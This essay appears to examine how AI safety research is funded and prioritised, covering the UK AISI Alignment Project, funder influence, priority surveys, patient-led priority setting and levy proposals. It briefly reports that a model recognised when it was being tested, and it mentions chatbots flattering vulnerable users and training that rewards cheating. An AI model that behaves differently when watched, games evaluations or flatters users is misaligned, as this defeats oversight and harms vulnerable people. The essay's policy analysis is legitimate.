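AISI's researchers also strongly influenced the call. In a post on the forum LessWrong, The Alignment Project explains that its team deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Many of the alignment questions deal with scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than the people checking them. In one version, called debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a less capable judge decides which is right. The post acknowledges that some areas get more detail because AISI's teams and their collaborators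 had worked on them.

Experts who write a funding call about their own subject can give applicants good advice, but they may overlook questions that nobody in their circle studies. AISI tried to limit this by accepting proposals on other topics. For more ideas, AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers applicants to lists from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The first two are AI developers, and the head of the third, a non-profit, advises the fund, so the lists are unlikely to cover every question that developers would rather avoid.

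The selection criteria may also rule out some useful work. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* requires every proposal to be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and to come from a team that can deliver it. To count as innovative, a proposal must "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work". The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis of the Six Cities study might have failed that test. A proposal to check an AI company's published safety results might also fail, though such checks are among the more valuable things an independent researcher could do.

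### What the grants pay researchers to study

The table places each of the 20 Systemic projects under one heading, based on its title and AISI's short description. The last column shows how many might produce a result some developer would not want. A project qualifies if it looks for faults in a kind of product that companies sell, or helps others investigate such faults.

| Topic | Projects | Possibly unwelcome to a developer |
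|---|---|---|
| AI in health, finance, law, transport and hazardous industry | 5 | 1 |
| Workplaces and local government | 3 | 0 |
| How AI agents compete and cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Accountability and learning from incidents | 2 | 1 |
| Security of AI systems | 2 | 1 |
| Misinformation | 2 | 0 |
| Privacy | 2 | 2 |
| How AI should make hard choices | 1 | 0 |

The five are studies of:

- the risks of using AI-generated data to develop self-driving cars
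- ways to investigate and learn from AI safety incidents
- the safety of AI agents that operate a computer
- the privacy risks of AI in smart wearable devices
- the ability of AI models to work out where someone took a photograph

These judgements are based on brief descriptions, and another reader might reasonably count three or eight. For instance, a study of how synthetic content can inflame unrest after an attack might embarrass the companies whose models produce such content, but developers also study misuse of their own models.

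Most of the other 15 questions seem neglected instead because nobody in particular is responsible for them. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London leads a project on how workplaces can deal with systemic risks from AI. An AI company has little to fear from a better-prepared workforce, but little reason to pay for the research. No title in the list mentions a specific company's model or a comparison of rival models. Such research would be the nearest equivalent to a drug trial that a manufacturer avoids.

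AISI highlighted three very different projects when it announced the Alignment Project grants. One is from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which is building a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. To reduce the risk of deception, LawZero trains the checking part to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue goals of its own.

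Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of rules and incentives to AI. Among other things, they are studying what an AI system should remember or forget, since designers can control an AI's memory in ways they can't control a person's.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions an ordinary optimiser will reach. Theirs should reach each solution with a known probability, which might make it possible to steer training towards safer ones. They will also study whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance.

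A developer has little reason to fear a better optimiser and might well adopt it. The same is true of most successful alignment methods, because a company can use them to make its products more reliable. Scientist AI is the most likely of the three to be unwelcome, because if it worked, regulators could ask why companies were selling more autonomous systems when a safer design existed. But a developer could use it to check its other models.

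Three showcase projects may not be typical of the other 57, but the call for proposals supports the same conclusion. The call was for research on ways to reduce the risks of misaligned AI. It did not include a request for studies of whether a particular company's safeguards work or whether a particular model was safe to release. Such studies were not excluded, because applicants could propose work on new threats and on policy.

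The Alignment Project therefore seems better suited to research that companies underfund than to research they avoid. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* similarly argues that frontier companies are in a unique position to do work that needs their models and large amounts of computing, while outsiders can explore theories that don't fit any company's plans. This division of labour is reasonable for developing new methods, but for judging the companies' own models, it would leave the most important evidence with the people who have the most to lose from it.

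### What the companies' money can influence

OpenAI says its grant allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review, without creating a new selection process or influencing the existing one. This is plausible because full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI's support became public in February 2026. At the average award, the £5.6m would pay for about 12 of the 60 projects.

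But AISI's guidance allowed every funder in the coalition to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The guidance dates from the launch, when Anthropic and AWS were already members, and it makes no exception for AI developers. This doesn't show that either company scored applications or steered money away from an awkward project. AISI may have added the rule for venture investors, who would not normally buy part of a company without assessing it first, or for funders that can only support researchers in their own country.

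AISI could settle much of this by naming the funder of each project and publishing the panel's ranking from before OpenAI joined. If OpenAI's money went to the next projects in line, its account would be correct. If some of the money went to lower-ranked projects instead, AISI could explain why.

Company money is also less of a concern when the research poses no threat to the company. OpenAI gains little by blocking a study of memory design. It would have a much stronger motive to block research if AISI used the same fund to test whether OpenAI had kept its safety promises, and AISI would be wise to agree on stricter rules before funding such tests.

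### Conflicts of interest, publication and cancellation

AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. Its guidance does not define a conflict or explain what an assessor who has one must do, whereas PCORI's recusal rule for its board does both. The government's standard grant agreement has a clause on conflicts of interest, but an agreement between DSIT and a university can't bind the companies that contribute to the fund.

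UK AISI lists Bengio among the advisers who guide the fund's direction and research focus, and the fund gave a grant to LawZero, which he founded. AISI does not say that advisers helped choose the projects, and Bengio may have had no part in this decision. He is one of the best-known scientists in the field, so it would be odd to bar every organisation connected with him. A published rule on when advisers must step aside would protect him and the fund from suspicion.

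The rules on publication are also loose. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI said that it would depend on the funder and the type of project, and that recipients should check before releasing results. Grantees must send AISI a final report, but the guidance does not guarantee that anyone else will see it. The output need not be a paper, since code, experiments, prototypes and services are also acceptable. Britain's Health Technology Assessment programme gives researchers much less opportunity to withhold disappointing findings.

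A standard DSIT agreement covers projects that the government funds directly. Recipients own what they produce, and the government gets a free licence to use and publish it. But the agreement defines confidential information to include anything the parties develop during the funded work. Read literally, that could cover the research results, although the definition excludes information that is already public. The wording probably comes from a general template. The online copy still contains a note in which an official asks a colleague whether a clause needs changing.

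Either side can also end the agreement with 30 working days' notice, without giving a reason. DSIT can suspend a grant, or demand its money back, if an employee of the recipient brings the department "into disrepute". Using that clause against a scientist who had published an inconvenient result would embarrass a minister, but a cautious university might still take the risk into account. The American budget office alarmed researchers by proposing a power to end grants "for convenience", and British recipients of this money have already accepted a similar term.

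For most projects, the short timescale is probably a bigger constraint. AISI recommended 4 to 6 months for projects it funds directly, compared with 6 to 24 months for the Alignment Project as a whole, though neither range was strict. The British government's financial year ends in March, so a project starting in mid-November would have had about four and a half months, which may explain the shorter range. Teams that needed two years would therefore have been better suited to funding from the partners, some of which could come from AI companies, than to government funding.

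AISI normally pays a month in arrears, after a project reports on its milestones. A university can easily wait for its money, but a two-person non-profit may struggle. AISI sometimes pays in advance when a grantee needs it.

### Access to the companies' models

Studying the most advanced AI systems requires permission from the companies that build them, as well as money and computing power. In a recruitment notice on *The Alignment Project*, UK AISI says that its staff have "priority access to top models". Companies grant the institute this access voluntarily.

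The fund offers grantees credits for cloud computing and API access to AI models, which they can use to test how released models behave and to experiment on models that developers have published in full. The credits do not let them look inside a company's private model or test it before release. OpenAI concedes that this kind of research is often difficult for outsiders.

This dependence could affect AISI's grants even if no company complained about one. AISI needs companies' cooperation to test their next models and wants their money for the fund, so officials have two reasons to prefer a theoretical project to one that might embarrass a developer. The Health Effects Institute also depends on its sponsors for money, but air pollution researchers can measure the air without a carmaker's permission.

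### The second round and Resolution

UK AISI planned to open a second round in summer 2026, and in March it was still telling researchers to expect one. By mid-August, the fund's website listed applications as closed, and UK AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It had announced no terms for a second round of the Alignment Project.

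By then, some of the people behind the fund had started a non-profit to do alignment research. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, launched Resolution (at first named Sequent) in June 2026. His co-founders included two members of AISI's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project, and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how AI systems learn. According to Resolution, more of the AISI team were to follow.

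Irving leads the new organisation, and its research directors report to him. The launch announcement still described him as AISI's chief scientist. Holding both posts for long would be awkward, because Resolution works on many of the subjects in AISI's call and might want to apply for AISI's grants. If he has since given up the government post, AISI has lost the scientist who presented the case for the fund at its launch.

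The departures may help explain why the second round did not open. AISI expected its Research Sponsors to talk to most grantees every month, so 60 projects would take a good deal of a small team's time even before anyone left. But the timing is the only evidence for this explanation. The government might also have run short of money or decided to fund something else.

Resolution soon had a far larger budget than the Alignment Project. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a guaranteed $108m, plus another $52m that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, calling this its biggest grant for technical AI safety so far. AISI and its 15 partners had pooled £27m for the Alignment Project, or about $36m at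 the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution. The guaranteed part of Resolution's grant alone is three times that amount.

Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to a confirmed grant. AISI's first round was due to take 14 to 16 weeks from launch to decision. Much of that difference comes from running an open competition, which gives unknown researchers a chance that private conversations do not. Resolution will pass on some of its money to others, but only from what it calls a small budget.

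Resolution chose not to join an AI company, partly so it could speak out if it found alignment was harder than hoped. It also argues that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them experimental. For now, it has a single funder. It hopes the wider field will soon receive much more money from the OpenAI Foundation and from donors who become rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors would choose which grants to make, but the amount available would depend on the success of the companies whose products the research is about.

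### Other governments' programmes

Canada has joined the Alignment Project, the British fund, but reserves its money for Canadian researchers. Its AI Safety Institute works through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, which offered up to $1m (presumably Canadian dollars) for projects. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that four Canadian researchers received support, including two of its own. The arrangement lets Canada take part in an international competition without running one, but its researchers have to fit a call written largely in London.

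Britain has a second public funder in this field, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. ARIA supports the Alignment Project and runs its own programme, Safeguarded AI. When the Alignment Project launched, an ARIA specialist said the agency was particularly interested in mathematically rigorous assurances about advanced AI. This is close to the more theoretical work in AISI's call, so a researcher whom one body turns down may be able to apply to the other.

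In the United States, the White House called for similar funding a week before AISI launched its fund, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Two government bodies are obvious candidates to provide it. The National Science Foundation has long run university grants, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, works directly with AI companies on testing. If they split the work, the body choosing the grants would not also have to keep companies cooperative, as AISI does. But the National Science Foundation is more exposed to the political fight over federal grants.

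### What AISI could already measure

It is too early to judge what any of these grants have achieved. The Alignment Project planned to choose its projects in November 2025, and some may run for two years. A good theoretical idea can take much longer than that to influence how companies train their models.

The Systemic grants are further along. Their projects were under way by June 2025, and AISI expected the main findings within 12 months of announcing the awards. AISI should therefore be able to report how many of the 20 teams finished, how many published, and whether any hospital, regulator or company has used the results. GIMBE did this for Italy's drug trials, and doing the same for 20 small grants would take a few weeks.

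For the Alignment Project, AISI could report how many teams started on time, how much of the computing provided they used, and how many had trouble getting access to a model. AISI also set out to attract people from other fields, such as economics and cognitive science, so a useful early sign would be whether they apply for more alignment funding when their grants end.

AISI is unusually well placed to estimate additionality, because 41 shortlisted teams did not receive a grant. Like the winners, they had passed the first stage and worked with an AISI researcher on a full proposal, so they make a much fairer comparison than the 700 teams that failed earlier. AISI could ask them whether they did the research anyway. If a quarter did (an invented figure), then perhaps 15 of the 60 funded projects would also have gone ahead without the grant, and the fund would have made the other 45 possible.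 As with any comparison based on rejected proposals, the winners might have been somewhat more likely to go ahead without a grant than the rejected teams were.

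## Who sets priorities for AI safety research

AISI's researchers wrote the call for the Alignment Project largely from their own and their colleagues' ideas. Larger groups of experts have also tried to agree on what AI safety researchers should study. The public has had less say over research, though several projects have asked people how governments should regulate AI or how chatbots should behave.

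### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for technical AI safety research. They produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which covers three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. It leaves out research on AI policy.

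A committee of eight academics prepared a draft before the meeting. They took proposals from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence backed by 33 governments, and from existing research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. Participants commented over several rounds, and the organisers kept the points that most participants agreed on. The result describes the field but does not rank its parts, so it is little help to a funder who can afford only some of the work.

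Only 11 of the 106 individual contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic or xAI, but the companies also influenced the draft through their published agendas. Seeking broad agreement can also favour topics that no participant strongly opposes. The document highlights "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that developers would gain from sharing even with competitors. A study comparing the safety records of rival products would rarely fit that description. Still, some of the priorities might make a developer uncomfortable, such as secure ways for outsiders to audit its systems.

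Staff from three funders, AISI, ARIA and Schmidt Sciences, also contributed. All three organisations backed the Alignment Project, which opened three months later. The meeting may have influenced what they funded, but the committee had used AISI's agenda when writing the draft, so any overlap could equally reflect AISI's influence on the meeting.

A second meeting in May 2026 led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. At least ten of them worked for AI developers, which this time included Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. The steering committee grew to 14 and now included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that large AI companies set up.

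The new edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, or preparing society for misuse and failures that aren't prevented. It also sorts the most urgent research into seven policy areas, including cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI systems, as well as child safety and mental health. The mental health priorities include real-world trials of how AI systems affect users, with systems released gradually as in clinical trials, and ways to identify vulnerable users.

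The contributors think the science on sexual images of children and other image-based abuse is fairly mature, and that the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A research funder can do little about companies that ignore methods they already have, except perhaps pay for studies identifying those companies.

The civil society contributors to both editions come mostly from organisations that specialise in AI, such as the Future of Life Institute. Neither list includes a parents' group, a patients' group or a trade union. The contributors could still read about harm to users and take it seriously, as the section on mental health shows, but few were included to speak from experience of it.

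### A survey that did rank the options

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, tried to give funders a ranking of research areas, which the Singapore meeting had not provided. Its *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) listed 105 areas, based mainly on a 2024 review of problems with large language models. About 15 experts suggested additions and changes. The team then invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew about, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025.

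Respondents rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10bn of economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that an extra $10m over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a "promise" score out of 25:

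promise = average importance × average tractability

The table shows the top six areas and one lower down, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting what new abilities models gain as they grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
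| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing for cyber-attack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 32 | Debate between AI systems | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |

The order at the top could easily change. Only three people rated the importance of the first area, and all gave it a 5. If a fourth had given it a 3, its average would have fallen to 4.5 and its score to 19.13, tying it with cyber-attack testing for fourth place. The sixth area's score is more reliable because 16 people rated it and they largely agreed.

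Developers also have some reason to neglect research on hidden abilities. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may want to understate what its model can do to satisfy regulators. Some companies have studied the problem anyway, but the conflict of interest makes it a good candidate for public funding.

In a survey that asked researchers to rate the fields they worked in, all but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few researchers think their own field is hopeless.

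The survey also left 29 areas unranked, including all 20 under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, because too few people rated them. O'Brien and colleagues had contacted 45 more experts in neglected categories, but still received too few ratings. They suggest that the many machine-learning academics in the sample may have tilted it towards topics popular in their field. A funder who reads only the ranking could easily assume that the missing areas were rated low.

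Even with more ratings, the definition of importance would have put some harms at a disadvantage. A product that made a million teenagers somewhat lonelier might not meet the threshold of 100 deaths or $10bn in costs. That threshold makes sense for a survey about severe risks, but choosing it is a judgement about which harms matter.

Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, about half held academic posts, over a quarter worked in industry research, and one worked mainly for a government. The exact number of respondents who worked for AI developers is unknown, because the survey was anonymous and industry includes more than the companies that build advanced AI.

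Funders were already moving in the direction the survey recommended. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had planned to spend $40m on 21 research areas, including tests of whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. Its call for proposals closed in April 2025, a month before the survey appeared.

AISI's Alignment Project included detailed questions on debate, which ranked only 32nd in a survey of specialists about what $10m could achieve in two years. This need not be a mistake, since AISI said it had looked for subjects the field underrated, and a survey with that budget and time limit is bound to favour practical testing over theory. But the difference shows how much a funder's priorities depend on which specialists it asks and how it asks them.

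### When patients chose the questions

In 2016 MindTech, a British research centre, proposed a James Lind Alliance partnership on digital technology for mental health, such as apps and online therapy. The partnership's participants chose research questions, unlike those in most public projects on AI.

In *Identifying research priorities for digital technology in mental healthcare*, Hollis, Sampson and colleagues describe rules that gave specialists less control than they had in Singapore. Researchers and charity staff could join the steering group's discussions, but the group could make decisions only if at least two people with experience of mental illness or of caring for someone were present, along with at least two health or social care workers. People who developed the technology or had a commercial interest in it could not join.

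In the first survey and a set of workshops, 644 people proposed questions. The organisers merged these and removed the ones that were too vague or beyond the partnership's scope, which left 137. Existing research had answered only three of them. In a second round, 628 people each picked their favourites from a random 45, so about 210 people saw each question. A workshop of 27 people then chose the Top 10 from a shortlist of 26.

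In 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released, the James Lind Alliance partnership on digital mental health published its research priorities. The first was to learn what patients gain and lose when they get mental health care through a device rather than in person, including the effect of losing human contact. Others were how to evaluate mental health apps and how well digital treatments work compared with seeing a therapist. These are requests for comparative effectiveness research, which app companies have much the same reason to avoid as drug companies do.

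The questions were broad, though. The first could cover almost any study of technology in mental health, so the participants did not specifically predict chatbot therapists. Hollis and colleagues found that more specific questions tended to rank lower. Participants broadly matched the British population in ethnicity and location. Most felt confident with digital technology, as most people in Britain do, and the organisers held five workshops for people who were less confident. But the organisers warn that the results may not apply to children or old people.

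It is unclear how much difference the list made. The NIHR planned to turn the priorities into calls for research, and the organisers intended to audit what happened to them. The guide for applicants *Research Priorities* recommends the list, but its examples of funded studies come from partnerships on dementia and palliative care. The NIHR is funding researchers at the University of Sheffield to compare internet-based therapy for depression with individual or group therapy. Their study is close to the partnership's first question, but a health service that already offers both treatments has good reason to compare them even without a list.

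### What the public is usually asked

Two better-known exercises on AI collected opinions on other subjects. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The same year, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of about 4,000 British adults. It asked how they felt about uses of AI such as facial recognition and cancer screening, and how they wanted governments to regulate those uses.

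The first exercise affected a model's behaviour, though the company decided what to do with the answers. The second gave governments evidence of public opinion. Participants in the two exercises were not asked which questions researchers should study, so a research funder had no list to act on. A funder could still use the answers to identify a subject that worries people, but somebody would then have to turn that worry into a research question.

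### Who notices a harm first

Advocates of public involvement argue that people affected by AI notice harms that specialists miss. The mental health partnership gives this some support, since its participants put the loss of human contact first while chatbots were still crude. The expert survey also supports it, because its specialists did not score whole subjects that concern ordinary users, such as privacy.

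The Singapore documents are mixed evidence. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* lists psychological harm among the developments since the previous meeting, after chatbots had been involved in suicides and had sometimes reinforced vulnerable people's harmful beliefs. It calls for broad testing before release, so that developers do not sell models with risks they don't know about. Specialists recognised the harm without a partnership, but only after people had been hurt. Users, parents or therapists might have raised it sooner.

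They might also have missed it. A chatbot that flatters someone and agrees with all their ideas can be pleasant to use, and the person it harms may be the last to complain. Relatives and clinicians would probably notice more, which is a good reason to include them, as the James Lind Alliance does.

Sceptics of public involvement argue that risks from future AI systems have no patients to consult, and that technical questions need expertise. They are right about some of the most important research. The safety organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested, and concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence about whether the model was aligned. Hardly anyone outside the field would have thought to ask how to test a model that recognises a test, so a funder that took all its questions from a public survey would probably neglect this one.

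Some people can help set research priorities even for risks that have no victims yet. People who run hospital computer systems, for example, can say which failures would hurt patients most, even if no AI system has yet attacked their hospital. They know little about how to stop a model from writing malicious code, but they can help decide what researchers should protect first.

Experts also disagree. In the survey, 12 people rated the importance of building AI systems that researchers can verify are safe. Their ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6 on the five-point scale, so some thought it vital and others nearly worthless. Choosing between these views takes technical knowledge, and a public vote would not settle it. Experts can also estimate the risks of a future catastrophe and of harm to today's teenagers, but they have no special authority on how to divide spending between the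 two, because that requires weighing one group's interests against another's.

Experts can try to take other people's interests into account. *Research priorities for data science and artificial intelligence in global health* (Song and Ekezie, 2026) reports on an exercise meant to make research fit the needs of poorer countries better. In it, 51 experts scored 155 ideas, partly on whether the research would promote equity. This is quicker and cheaper than consulting patients in dozens of countries, but it relies on the experts to guess correctly what those patients need.

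The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. A teenager doesn't need to know how to design a trial to ask whether a chatbot is making her friends withdraw from other people, just as patients in a James Lind Alliance partnership leave the methods to researchers. The case for letting experts set priorities is strongest for questions about how AI systems work inside and how to control them, while the case for participation is strongest where people already use a product and researchers can measure its effects on them.

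### Illustration: a partnership on teenagers' AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to as a friend or partner. No partnership described here has dealt with them, and the following sketch of how such a partnership might work is entirely invented.

This partnership's scope would need to be defined carefully so that it covers any chatbot that teenagers use for company, whatever their reason. The digital mental health partnership covered any technology, even social media, as long as the intended use was to benefit people's mental health. That could include a companion chatbot that a teenager turns to for help with depression, but might leave out the same chatbot used for fun.

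Twelve people would sit on the steering group:

- four teenagers aged 14 to 18, including some who use companions every day and some who have stopped
- four parents or carers
- four professionals: a child psychiatrist, a school counsellor, a youth worker and a GP

A neutral adviser would chair the panel, and decisions would require at least two members of each group to be present. Researchers could advise but not vote. Companies could supply facts, such as how many of their users are under 18, but would have no seat.

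Teenagers can help to set research priorities. *Defining research priorities for youth public mental health* describes three earlier exercises in which young people did so, including a James Lind Alliance partnership led by the McPin Foundation, a mental health charity. The hardest people to reach would be those who hide their use from adults, so the first survey should be anonymous and should not depend on schools or parents to distribute it. The organisers should also count teenagers' and parents' votes separately and publish both, since the children's priorities in the childhood cancer partnership were quite different from the adults'.

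Suppose the partnership produced these three questions:

1. Do AI companions make teenagers more or less lonely?
2. When a teenager tells a companion about self-harm, which replies lead them to seek help from a person?
3. What happens to teenagers when a company changes or withdraws a companion they are attached to?

For the first question, giving a companion to teenagers who do not use one would be hard to justify, because it might harm them. Researchers could instead recruit existing users who are willing to stop for a month, and randomly choose half of them to stop. They would need about 390 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in loneliness of a fifth of a standard deviation at the 5% significance level. If a fifth dropped out, they would have to recruit about 980 in all. At £500 each, that would cost £490,000, more than twice the largest grant from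 AISI's Systemic or Challenge programmes.

Such a trial would show how a month's break affects people willing to take one. Teenagers who could not face stopping would not enrol, and they may be the ones most affected. To learn about them and about effects over several years, the funder would also have to pay for a study that followed a wider group of teenagers without asking them to change anything.

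The second question raises more serious ethical problems, since nobody could deliberately give a suicidal teenager a worse reply. Researchers could start by working with young people and clinicians to write realistic conversations, then send them to each product and have clinicians judge the replies. They would need to repeat this whenever a company updated its model. But these tests would show only which replies clinicians prefer. To find out which replies lead to real help, researchers would need teenagers to share their conversations and say what they did afterwards. That study would also need a plan for what to do when a participant seemed to be in danger.

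The companies could provide far more conversations, but they would have the most to lose from this study. The funder should agree on publication rules with them before accepting their data, and fund a version of the study that could go ahead without it.

The third question depends on timing, because researchers who apply for money after a company withdraws a companion will have no record of how its users felt beforehand. A funder would have to pay for short monthly surveys of a group of teenagers, perhaps for two years, in the expectation that some product would change during that time. Researchers could then compare its users with those of products that stayed the same. An investigator-led funder might see this as paying to study something that hasn't happened yet, so the question is a good candidate for commissioned funding.

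The partnership would also have to change how it decides that a question has been answered. The James Lind Alliance's three-year limit on the age of reviews would be too long, because companies may replace the models behind AI companions within months. Before dropping a question, the steering group should check whether the products in the studies still resemble the ones teenagers use.

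## What a public-interest research funder for AI would need

Even if the hypothetical partnership on AI companions agreed on its research questions, it might not get them answered. Someone would have to fund the trials, and the companies would have to share data and let researchers publish whatever they found. Researchers and campaigners have made proposals for each of these, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

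### Who should pay

Several proposals aim to increase AI companies' own spending on safety. In October 2023, prominent researchers called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, according to Insurance Journal's *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (2023). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) proposes a tax credit for companies' own safety research. It cites the example of OpenAI, which in 2023 promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team and disbanded the team less than a year later.

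A tax credit would make such promises cheaper to keep, but the company would still choose which questions to study. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight kinds of research that would qualify, including security, governance and data privacy. That list is broad enough that companies could claim the credit for work they already do.

A funder outside the companies could get its money in three main ways.

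| Source | Who can withdraw the money | What the amount depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Annual public budget | The legislature, or an administration that declines to spend it | Politics and the state of public finances |
| Company donations | The companies | Profits and goodwill |
| Levy | The legislature, by changing the law | The industry's sales, unless the law fixes a total |

Company donations can be large. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed $200m to an Economic Futures Research Fund, which will support trials and evaluations of public policies that the company considers promising. This research may be useful, but a fund with this purpose is unlikely to pay for a comparison of Anthropic's products with its competitors'.

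A levy could raise similar sums without giving the companies that choice. In May 2026 Anthropic put its annual run rate, meaning recent revenue projected over a full year, at more than $47bn. A levy of 0.1% on that one company would raise about:

0.001 × $47bn = $47m a year

The Alignment Project's entire pool was £27m (about $36m). METR (2025), a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5m in 2026, so the levy would cover nine of them.

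However, private donors can already match these sums. METR raised commitments of around $71m in the six months to August 2026, and Coefficient Giving promised Resolution up to $160m. The case for a levy therefore depends more on who could withdraw the money than on how much it would raise.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest a pooled fund instead. The leading AI companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10m to $50m. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so that no company paid its own assessor. Koivula and Tlaie cite Enron, whose auditor overlooked signs of fraud while earning millions from the company in consulting fees.

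Their plan sets no minimum term and relies on companies to join, so one could leave after a report it disliked. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for payment, because a company that rents its computers may have little of it. A levy on revenue would avoid both problems, but it has objections of its own:

- Companies may pass the levy on to customers. At 0.1%, that would add two cents to a $20 monthly subscription. Customers also stand to gain from the research, so there is nothing obviously unfair about their paying for it.
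- Companies may relocate. A government can prevent this by charging the levy on sales to its own residents, wherever the seller is based. But a country that provided a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would then raise only $4.7m from it, so smaller countries would need to pool their money.
- The funder may come to depend on the industry's growth. If its research led to restrictions that cut sales by 30%, its budget would fall by 30% too. Italy's levy on drug promotion shrank when companies spent less on marketing.

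The law could deal with the last objection by fixing the total and dividing it among companies by market share. If the total were $100m, a company with 40% of sales would pay $40m whether the industry grew or shrank. But Koivula and Tlaie's formula was meant to make the budget keep pace with AI development, and a fixed total would not. A legislature could reset the total every five years, which would threaten the funder less than an annual vote.

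If an AI tax paid for the funder, the law would need to reserve a share of the revenue for research from the start, because larger and more popular programmes would otherwise probably absorb it. An article in The Asset lists safety research as one possible use of an AI tax, alongside power grids, worker training and mental health. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the equity of certain AI companies to pay dividends to Americans, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*.

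PCORI's ten-year funding term is a reasonable model. A review halfway through could check whether the funder had finished and published its studies, without giving legislators a yearly chance to punish it for the results.

### Access to products, data and computers

A researcher with a large grant may still be unable to study an AI company's systems. Researchers need different kinds of access for different questions.

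| What researchers need | Example of a question | Possible way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test a product | Does a chatbot give dangerous advice to a 14-year-old? | A safe harbour for researchers |
| Usage data | How long do teenagers spend talking to AI companions? | A legal right to data |
| A model's inner workings | Can researchers tell from these when a model is lying? | Published models run on public computers |
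| Training records and unreleased models | Did training reward a model for cheating? | Evaluators inside the company |

To answer the first question, researchers might have to pose as children and try to provoke bad answers. A company's terms of service may forbid both, and the company could close their accounts or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore proposes two commitments for AI companies. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test products in good faith and follow established practice for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing these researchers' accounts because of the testing.

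The paper's most important condition is that companies should not be the sole judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. Otherwise a company could withdraw the protection when a result embarrassed it. The commitments would be a small burden on companies, but some people would pretend to be researchers while looking for ways to misuse a model. Someone would have to distinguish them from real researchers, and a public funder could help by registering the projects it supports. A safe harbour would still let researchers test a product only from the outside.

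Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to private data from the largest online platforms and search engines so that they can study risks to society. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks the application and sends it to the company. Before the Act, researchers depended on platforms to share data voluntarily, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

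According to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, applicants must disclose who funds the project and commit to publishing the results. Companies should publish catalogues of their data, but under the European Commission's detailed rules, researchers can also request data that the catalogues omit. This is useful because a company could otherwise withhold data by leaving it out of its catalogue.

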